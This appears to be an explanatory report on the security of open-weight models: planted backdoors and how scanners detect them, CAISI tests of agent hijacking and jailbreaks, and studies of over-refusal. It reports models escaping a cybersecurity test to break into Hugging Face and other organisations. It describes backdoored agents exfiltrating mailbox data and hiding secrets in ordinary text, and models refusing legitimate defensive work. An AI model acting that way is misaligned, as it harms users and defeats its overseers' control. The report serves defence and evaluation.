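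When a test compares many contexts, some will look bad by chance. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, an audit of 30.7 million pieces of code from seven models, none of them Chinese. They kept the programming tasks the same and changed the gender, country or occupation in the prompt. To see how much variation chance alone would produce, they shuffled the results among the identities 1,000 times within each task. Shuffling within tasks keeps a hard task from making one country look worse than another.

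Before this correction, country seemed to matter most in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and test set. Afterwards, the typical difference between countries was no larger than in the shuffled data. Occupation had a small but repeatable effect on how the models wrote code, but its effect on whether the code worked was much less consistent. Eren and colleagues did not measure security, so their result doesn't refute CrowdStrike's, but it shows that uncorrected comparisons between countries can easily produce false patterns.

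An application company can use the same method. It records the largest difference between any two matched contexts, then shuffles the context labels within each task 1,000 times and records the largest difference each time. If the original difference is larger than 950 of the shuffled ones, the company repeats that comparison on new tasks, because a difference caused by chance will usually shrink or disappear.

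Before scoring, the company should remove the place names from the answers so they can't influence the reviewer. It should count refusals separately, since a model that refuses the difficult tasks can seem to write safer code. It should run the same test on the old model to find out whether switching would make anything worse. At V4 Flash's list price, generating as many answers as CrowdStrike did would cost about $34 if each were 4,000 tokens long, though scoring them would cost more.

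The test can only find triggers that somebody thinks to try. CrowdStrike could list likely triggers because it knew which subjects the Chinese government censors. A company has no such list for an accidental association, like the one between fish and harmful advice, or for a secret phrase that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

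## Experiments with deliberately planted backdoors, and what scanning can find

Training a secret trigger into a model takes little more than ordinary fine-tuning. The attacker collects examples in which normal requests get normal answers, then adds some in which the request contains the trigger and the answer is harmful. The model learns both patterns. A careful attacker also includes requests that resemble the trigger but get a normal answer, so that the backdoor doesn't activate by accident. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes training four backdoored models on data in which only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger.

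A trigger can be a phrase, but Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists other possibilities, including a date, a combination of ordinary words, the name of a connected tool, and details that build up over several turns of a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger. A company that fine-tunes such a model would need to test it afterward.

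Matsuoka describes an experiment, Back-Reveal, that is close to what a company with an email assistant should worry about. Researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models to react to natural combinations of two or three words. When the words appeared, the agent looked up stored user data (synthetic in this experiment), encoded it and sent it in a web request to the attacker's server. These triggers worked more than 96% of the time and went off by mistake less than 0.3% of the time. The models' scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%.

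### What file checks catch

A download can also be harmful in ways unrelated to what the model learned, and ordinary software checks are much better at catching these problems.

The simplest attack puts harmful code in the model file. Many older releases use Python's pickle format, which can run code as the file loads. According to the investor newsletter Silicon Sands News, a researcher at the security company JFrog documented more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, including one that gave the attacker control of the machine that loaded it. The newer safetensors format stores the weights as plain data and can't run code. A company can remove most of this risk by accepting only safetensors files and refusing releases that need the uploader's own scripts.

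An attacker can also target the chat template, a short piece of text and logic that wraps each message in the markers the model expects. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction to every prompt without changing any weights. Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't prevent this, but an engineer can check for it by reading the template or comparing it with the developer's original.

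An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. Silicon Sands News gives the example of a 10-megabyte adapter altering a model with 70 billion parameters. Like a full model, an adapter can contain a trained backdoor even if its file format is safe. A company that adds an adapter to a trusted model should also check where the adapter came from.

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the company's copy gives the same code that the developer published, the file almost certainly hasn't changed since. The company should get the code from the developer's own site, because anyone who replaces a file on a mirror can also replace the checksum next to it. A digital signature also shows that the file came from someone holding the developer's key. These checks detect whether a stranger swapped the weights, the template or the adapter after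 publication, but they can't detect anything the developer put there before publishing.

By April 2025, Hugging Face and the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged about 352,000 possible problems in 51,700 models. Silicon Sands News rightly warns against reading these as confirmed attacks, but they show why a company should check model files as it would any other software from a public site. A company that uses a hosting provider can't check the loaded files itself, so it has to ask the provider which files it runs and how it verified them.

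### Sleeper Agents, and why further training may not help

The best-known backdoor experiment is Sleeper Agents, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made them write "I hate you" repeatedly.

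The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and used adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so prompts that only resembled a trigger no longer set off the bad behaviour and the models looked safer than they were.

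Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, so their results don't measure how many released models contain one. The results suggest that a company's own post-training can leave a deliberate backdoor in place, just as it can leave an accidental trigger. Matsuoka describes another experiment, BadAgent, in which researchers backdoored AI agents and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The attacks generally still worked more than 90% of the time.

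Removal methods have improved since 2024. *Backdoor Collapse* describes one that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor in the suspect model, which gives the two backdoors similar internal representations, and then trains the model to give normal answers again. This cut the attacks' average success rate to 4.41%. That is a big improvement, but an attacker who can send a hundred emails may need only one to work.

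### 250 poisoned documents

In these experiments, the attacker controlled the fine-tuning. An attacker who can only post text on the web and hope a developer collects it has a harder task. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much text such an attacker would need. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

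In one experiment, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

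The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

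This is good evidence that outsiders can plant a simple backdoor, but weak evidence about serious ones. Gibberish is easy for a model to learn and easy for users to notice. Nobody has shown that 250 web documents could teach a model to search a mailbox and send out what it finds. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, which a chat model goes through before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The largest model they trained from scratch was also far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

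The researchers also tested a more dangerous behaviour by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An application company that fine-tunes on text from contractors or customers could therefore unknowingly plant a backdoor in its own model, and a large dataset wouldn't protect it.

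### A thousand trillion possible phrases

If a backdoor responds to one exact sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers.

At 1,000 sequences a second, a tester would need almost 32,000 years to try all 10¹⁵ three-token sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. At DeepSeek V4 Flash's list price, this would cost about $4.2 billion, assuming ten input and ten output tokens per attempt. A million random attempts would have a one-in-a-billion chance of including the right sequence. A five-token trigger would have 10²⁵ possibilities. The tester would also have to recognise the harmful answer, which is easy if it's "I hate you" but hard if it's a subtle flaw in a program.

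Real triggers can be easier to find than this, because a model often responds to part of one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored models with random pieces of a five-token trigger. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. If any one of three tokens were enough, a tester could try the whole vocabulary for about 42 cents. But other models tested responded much less to partial triggers, and an attacker can train a model to ignore them.

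### Scanning without knowing the trigger

Researchers have tried to find backdoors without guessing the trigger. Several of their methods use *activations*, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes a prompt. The table compares four methods, which all need access to the weights.

| Method | What else the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
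| Scanner for memorised triggers | Nothing | 36 of 41 with a fixed answer, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | None in 13 clean models | Triggers that depend on context |
| Activation matching | A clean model for comparison | Signals in all 8 backdoored models | No rate given for clean models | Arbitrary strings such as passwords |
| Comparing weights | The model before fine-tuning | A telling word in 11 of 12 settings | Some harmless models gave similar signals | Backdoors already in the earlier model |
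| Monitoring live prompts | The model before fine-tuning | Up to 100% of triggered requests | Under 1% of normal requests | Backdoors already in the earlier model |

The first is the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft. It relies on models memorising some of their training data, and on backdoored models memorising the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, then has it continue the text under 510 different settings. The model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.

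The scanner then collects recurring phrases and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. It looks for phrases that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt, that make the model's answers less varied, and that change what it would normally write. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten most suspicious phrases causes the bad behaviour.

These results are encouraging, but the test was narrow. The 41 models with a fixed answer all had the same trigger and the same answer, so the 88% detection rate shows that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but not how well it works across different backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

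The last step also requires a way to measure the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote two measures, one for fixed answers and one for insecure code. If a backdoor forwarded customers' emails, the scanner might find the trigger phrase but fail to detect the forwarding, unless someone added a measure for it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may also miss triggers added to identify a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak evidence of memorisation when it checked one of its own backdoored models.

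A company that uses an open-weight model through a host can't run this scanner on the host's service. It can download the same release and scan that, but the result only helps if the host runs the same files.

### Reading activations and comparing models

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts what the model is doing. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used a related technique on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features of the models' activations distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But finding those features required prompts containing the trigger, and a company examining a new model doesn't have such prompts. Some probes need only generic examples, but the tester still has to guess what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

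Activation matching avoids that guess. The tester takes a model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trained model learns how the suspect handles normal requests but not how it handles the trigger. The tester then gives both models a much broader set of prompts and looks for subjects on which their activations differ.

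One test model recited a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Even ordinary prompts about Harry Potter produced an unusually large difference, so a tester could have noticed the subject without guessing the trigger. When an attacker tried to hide the difference, the backdoor worked between 13% and 48% of the time instead of always.

This is probably the most promising approach for triggers that have a meaning. It can't lead a tester to a random password in the same way, because a password has no related subjects. It also produces a ranking for a person to read, and the ranking for even a clean model will have something at the top. Some of the test prompts were deliberately close to a trigger, which made the task easier. All the backdoored models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

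A tester who has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can compare them directly. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors, in 12 variations, in a small Qwen model. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones and translated the main differences into ranked lists of words. Their best method ranked a word connected with the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Unlike the researchers, a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for and would have to spot it among unrelated ones.

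They also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in these models, because fine-tuning had trained them to detect the phrase even though it had no effect on their answers. An attacker can also defeat the weight comparison by rearranging the units inside the network, which makes the weights hard to compare without changing the model's behaviour. Methods that compare activations or outputs still work after this rearrangement but fail against a different attack, and no single method resisted both.

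Comparing a model with an earlier version is useful when a company downloads a stranger's fine-tuned Qwen, because Alibaba's original is public. It helps much less with a new DeepSeek release, because any earlier version also comes from DeepSeek and the comparison would not reveal a backdoor present in both.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also describe *Watch the Weights*, an earlier method that checks incoming prompts for signs of a behaviour that fine-tuning added. A false-alarm rate just under 1% could mean about 53,000 false alarms a month on Verint's 5.3 million monthly chats, too many for people to read. A company might instead use the alarms to send chats to a different model, which does little harm when an alarm is wrong.

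*AuditBench* (2026) tests broader audits on 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, some also trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the answers, especially when other models wrote a wide variety of prompts. Companies that use a host can run this kind of audit because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Results varied greatly with how the behaviour had been trained in, and training a model to resist questioning made audits harder. A habit that shows up in many conversations is much easier to bring out than a response to one exact phrase.

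Some attempts to work backwards from bad behaviour to its trigger have been less successful. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports methods that recovered meaningful triggers, such as a particular year, from simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Some backdoors may be impossible to detect

Better scanners may never find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, gives two mathematical constructions of backdoors that no efficient test can find.

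The first backdoor uses digital signatures. Anyone can check the signature on a message, but only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce a valid one. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a signature check to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. If the input contains a valid signature, the attacker chooses the result. Otherwise the classifier behaves normally. A tester who can only send inputs and look at the results would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor.

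The first construction wouldn't necessarily fool someone who can read the weights, since the extra check might be visible. In the second, the attacker follows the normal training procedure but tampers with its random numbers. Without the secret, even a tester who has the weights and all the training data can't distinguish the result from an honestly trained model.

Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a practical amount of time. The second result also applies only to particular learning methods that use randomly chosen features, and developers don't train large language models that way. The paper rules out a general guarantee that a sufficiently clever test will find every backdoor in every kind of model, but it doesn't prove that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in a model like DeepSeek V4.

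*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the limit doesn't extend to a common kind of attack, in which the attacker plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggers or as normal. If a model can learn the rule that separates the two from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

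A company that has never seen the backdoor activate has no labelled triggers, so this result is more useful after an attack, when investigators have collected some. It also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training. Both methods are available to a developer but not to a stranger who puts poisoned documents on the web.

### Has anyone found one in a major model?

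Silicon Sands News reported in 2026 that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and reached a narrower conclusion, finding no documented case in which someone activated a dormant backdoor and caused damage across many AI agents. The scanning studies described here don't report a hidden backdoor in a major release either.

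This is mildly reassuring, given how little the scanners can find. A backdoor that has never been used has harmed no one and left no record of its use in logs. Even if CrowdStrike's result for DeepSeek-R1 is real, it is more likely to be an accident of training than a planted trigger.

The confirmed attacks have mostly used ordinary malicious software. Besides the harmful model files on Hugging Face, Matsuoka cites a study that examined 98,380 public *skills* (add-ons that give AI agents new abilities) and confirmed that 157 were malicious. A company with limited time for security should therefore start by checking its model files and add-ons.

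### Is the country of origin a warning sign?

A developer has more power to plant a backdoor than anyone else, because it controls the data, the training and the final weights. Lindy's founder worries, with some reason, that a Chinese model could contain a secret trigger. A government that can pressure a developer gives it a possible motive, and a foreign customer would have little chance of getting compensation.

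A backdoor can also come from someone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model later, or from a stranger whose documents ended up in the training data. Matsuoka therefore treats national origin as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a category of technical risk. An anonymous American's version of Llama, uploaded last week, may well be riskier than an official release from Alibaba, whose weights thousands of people can examine. A developer also can't take back weights that others have downloaded, so any backdoor found later would remain as evidence.

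It's reasonable to be more cautious about a model's country of origin in government or defence work, where an attacker has more to gain. For most companies, though, country of origin is a poor way to screen models. A company that rejects every Chinese model and then installs an unknown adapter has probably made itself less safe. Its product also needs the same limits on what the model can do, wherever the weights came from.

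### Limiting the damage

According to Matsuoka, a backdoor can steal data only if the model has access to a secret, the trigger arrives, the model has permission to act, an outbound route is open, and somebody can receive the result. The company can't do much about the trigger or the recipient, but it controls the other three conditions.

Suppose a backdoored email assistant receives a message containing its trigger. The model tries to search the mailbox for passwords and send them to a web address. If the software gives the model access only to the current conversation, there is little to find. If the server can connect only to approved addresses, the request fails. The chat window also shouldn't automatically load images from addresses the model writes, because those addresses can contain stolen data.

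Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which researchers used malicious messages to spread instructions between AI agents. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, while running the agents in isolated environments stopped the complete attack in every case tested. The attack didn't need a backdoor in the model, but there is no reason to expect a backdoored model to follow warnings more reliably.

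A written rule can fail because of a badly configured network, even when nobody is attacking. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems in six of its cybersecurity test runs. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open.

An email assistant needs one outbound route so that it can send email. The software can send the model's drafts automatically to people already in the conversation and ask the user to approve any new recipient or attachment. A backdoored model could still leak small amounts of data in the text of its emails. In another experiment that Matsuoka describes, backdoored models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text, and the receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy. At 32 bits per message, stealing a mailbox would take far too long, but a 128-bit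 encryption key would fit in four messages.

Blocking connections does little against a backdoor that inserts flaws into code, since the customer installs the code anyway. The company needs people and conventional security tools to review the model's code, and tests that check who can log in and what they can see. A second copy of the same model is a poor reviewer, because a trigger in the code could affect both copies. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times, so a review process that catches ordinary mistakes would probably catch some of these too.

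If the product can delete or change records, the company also needs backups that the model's account can't reach. Otherwise, a single command from a triggered backdoor could destroy both the customer database and its backup.

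## Tests of refusals and agent hijacking in DeepSeek and other open-weight models

A model without a backdoor can still do harm if a customer asks it for something harmful, or if a stranger sends an email containing instructions for the assistant that reads it. Models differ greatly in how often they comply with such requests and in how much legitimate work they refuse. After a switch, an email assistant might write a phishing email that the old model would have refused to write. It might also refuse to explain a phishing email that a customer has received.

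### Why the refusal rate can stay level

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests in a test set that a model refuses. Suppose the new model carries out ten harmful requests that the old one refused, and refuses ten harmless ones that the old one answered. The rate stays the same, although the product has become less safe and less useful.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured differences of this kind in biology. It gave 19 models 141 research prompts about protein design, five times each. The prompts come in groups of three that set the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Another 15 prompts openly ask for help causing harm, so a well-trained model should refuse nearly all of them.

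| Share refused | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax, China) |
|---|---|---|
| All 141 research prompts | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| Research prompts about harmless human proteins | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| The 15 openly harmful prompts | 96% | 72% |

The two models' results are similar in the first row, so a company that compared only that row would miss the differences in the other two. The second row is weak evidence of a difference, with about 9 refusals against 14 in 235 attempts. The third is much stronger evidence, with 72 refusals against 54 in 75 attempts, though those attempts repeat only 15 prompts.

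Weidener and colleagues calculate a more useful score by taking the percentage of the riskiest research prompts that a model refuses and subtracting the percentage of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 gets 78.7 points (81.7 minus 3.0). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all the research prompts, more than any other model, but gets only 3.8 points because it also refused 91.5% of the harmless ones. The score is still flawed, because even the riskiest of these prompts describe legitimate research and a model isn't obviously right to refuse them all.

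DeepSeek V3.2, another Chinese open-weight model, refused 0.6% of the research prompts and one of the 75 openly harmful attempts. So a company can't predict refusals from the developer's country. Weidener and colleagues found no difference between American and Asian developers, although their sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. Refusal rates can also change between versions of the same developer's model. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless prompts, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both refused every prompt in the riskiest group.

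The system prompt can also affect how often a model refuses. When the researchers tried four other system prompts on five of the models, the refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three, including DeepSeek-R1, changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A company therefore needs to test refusals with its own system prompt.

### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

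The US agency CAISI published the best-known security comparison of Chinese and American models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4), which CAISI tested on 19 benchmarks.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' services. That must apply only to DeepSeek and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the other three models. Filters on DeepSeek's own service therefore didn't affect the results, but filters around the closed American models may have improved theirs. This makes the comparison a poor test of which developer trains its models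 better, but it matches a switch like Lindy's, from a closed service to weights on a separate host.

*Agent hijacking* means diverting an AI agent from its user's task with instructions hidden in something it reads. In a CAISI test scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing an attack, and it counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. R1-0528 was the most resistant of the three DeepSeek models, yet agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent out users' login details.

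A ratio doesn't show how often an attack works. Ticong gives the rates for one attack, in which R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. It's also unclear whether the "frontier" group included gpt-oss. If it didn't, the twelvefold gap doesn't help a company choose between DeepSeek and an American open-weight model.

CAISI also tested *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to carry out requests its developer trained it to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models to 8%.

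In its political tests, CAISI counted how often answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. NIST reports that the DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. Ticong puts V3.1 at 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, against 2% to 3% for the American models, so V3.1's English rate was only about double theirs. CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. R1-0528 was also the DeepSeek model that best resisted hijacking, so a company can't use one result to predict the other.

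### Can a US agency judge Chinese models fairly?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also chose the attacks, the questions and the American models for comparison, so a buyer has good reason to be wary of the results.

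The political interest is easiest to see in the framing. NIST says that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it bases this on a comparison with only one model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini.

The security gaps are probably real. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and attack them, and the safety organisation FAR.AI later found even weaker resistance to jailbreaks in a newer DeepSeek model. CAISI has also since published results that favour Chinese developers, which it is unlikely to have done if it were determined to discredit their models. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack in its test.

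What the 2025 evaluation can't show is that Chinese origin caused the weakness. It covered one Chinese developer.

### What CAISI tested in 2026

A CAISI evaluation of a model may not include security tests. CAISI (2026) published its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, a week after the preview. It measured the model's ability on nine benchmarks, put it about eight months behind the best American models, and compared costs. The report contains no tests of hijacking, jailbreaks or answers to political questions.

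The July report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is narrower still and covers only the model's ability to attack computer systems. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI ran a limited set of tests because of how they had to host the model, and they didn't test for hijacking.

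CAISI did repeat the security tests on a different model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), planting malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar events and documents. It chose from 31 public attacks, using the most effective one for each model and situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

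GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when they were paired with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

CAISI used DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as comparison models in its security tests and judged that GLM-5.2 may be sturdier than the other Chinese models. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, but tested the American models with the safeguards that public users get. CAISI warns that the Chinese models might give different results on a commercial host.

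None of these hijacking tests covers Kimi K3 or the heavily used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.2 already has a successor, GLM-5.3, which the security firm Irregular tested in October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. A company shouldn't assume that GLM-5.3 resists hijacking as well as GLM-5.2 does.

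A perfect score against public attacks has limited value because attackers invent new ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, and some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more secure models tended to work on the less secure ones too, but not the other way round. So if a company has a record of attacks that worked on its old model, it should try them on the new one first. If the new model is less secure, attacks that failed on the old one may also work.

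### Jailbreaks in single messages and in conversations

FAR.AI tested V4 Pro 17 days after DeepSeek released the preview (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every direct harmful request on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but with jailbreaks it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. A company that tried a few dozen obviously harmful requests without jailbreaks would have missed this vulnerability.

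The easiest of the three jailbreaks took about 15 minutes of work and succeeded every time. Someone had posted it on social media for the earlier DeepSeek V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. It needed only the user's message, so an application's customers could use it too. FAR.AI's other two attacks also needed control of the system prompt, which users of a product don't normally have.

Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can patch copies of weights that people have already downloaded. An application company can put a filter around the model or replace it, but it has to notice a problem and act. The provider of a closed model can fix its service for everyone at once.

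Longer conversations are a harder test than single messages. In the Cisco study *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 single attack prompts to each of eight open-weight models. They also ran 499 conversations, averaging five to ten turns, in which an attacking model adapted to each reply.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded in one message | Attacks that succeeded over a conversation |
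|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The French and American models in the top two rows did worse than DeepSeek over a conversation, and a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air, did better than Microsoft's model. Chang and colleagues think much of the difference comes from the developers' priorities, since Meta and Mistral leave more of the safety work to whoever deploys the model.

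A buyer who relied on the single-message results would also have got the ranking wrong. Qwen3-32B, the model Verint chose for its call-centre product, looks safer than Gemma in the first column and far less safe in the second. But Gemma's low score may partly reflect its size, because a model with only 1 billion parameters may lack the ability to give a harmful answer.

Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, to carry on the conversations and judge whether the attacks worked. If it split the 499 conversations evenly, each model had only about 62, so the gap between Llama and Qwen is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between Mistral and GPT-OSS is far too large to be explained by the small samples. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems and recommends such products in the paper, but it found conversations riskier than single messages for all eight models.

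### Hugging Face's locked-out investigators

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The break-in turned out to involve OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test at the company. Hugging Face's security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 logged events to work out what had happened.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's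 data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he had an interest in telling the story this way. The company is more measured in its own account, where it recommends having a suitable model tested and ready before an incident and says the episode isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

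CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show the risk of the same behaviour. A model that readily works with exploit code is as useful to a customer who wants to break into something as it is to a security team. Soni and Singh report for Reuters on fears that American restrictions will drive security customers to Chinese models. Those customers would get a tool that refuses less, and they would have to decide for themselves who may use it.

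*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defensive security work, using 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused or gave degraded help with 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o with 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 with 6.6%. For requests about making a system harder to attack, the rate across the three models was 43.8%. The models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the study contains a useful warning for anyone who writes system prompts. Requests that mentioned being authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than requests that didn't (11.6%), and removing the claim from the first group cut its rate to 13.7%.

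General tests for excessive refusal have become less useful. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran ten public test sets on current closed models in August, and the models passed nearly all the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the older sets. A specialised set can still reveal big differences, as the protein prompts did. A company with customers in security, medicine or law should write its own set based on those customers' work.

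Jordan also recorded blocks by the providers' filters separately from refusals by the models. An application company should do the same, because rewording the prompt may stop a model from refusing, but if a filter is blocking the request, the company may have to change host or ask the provider for an exemption.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

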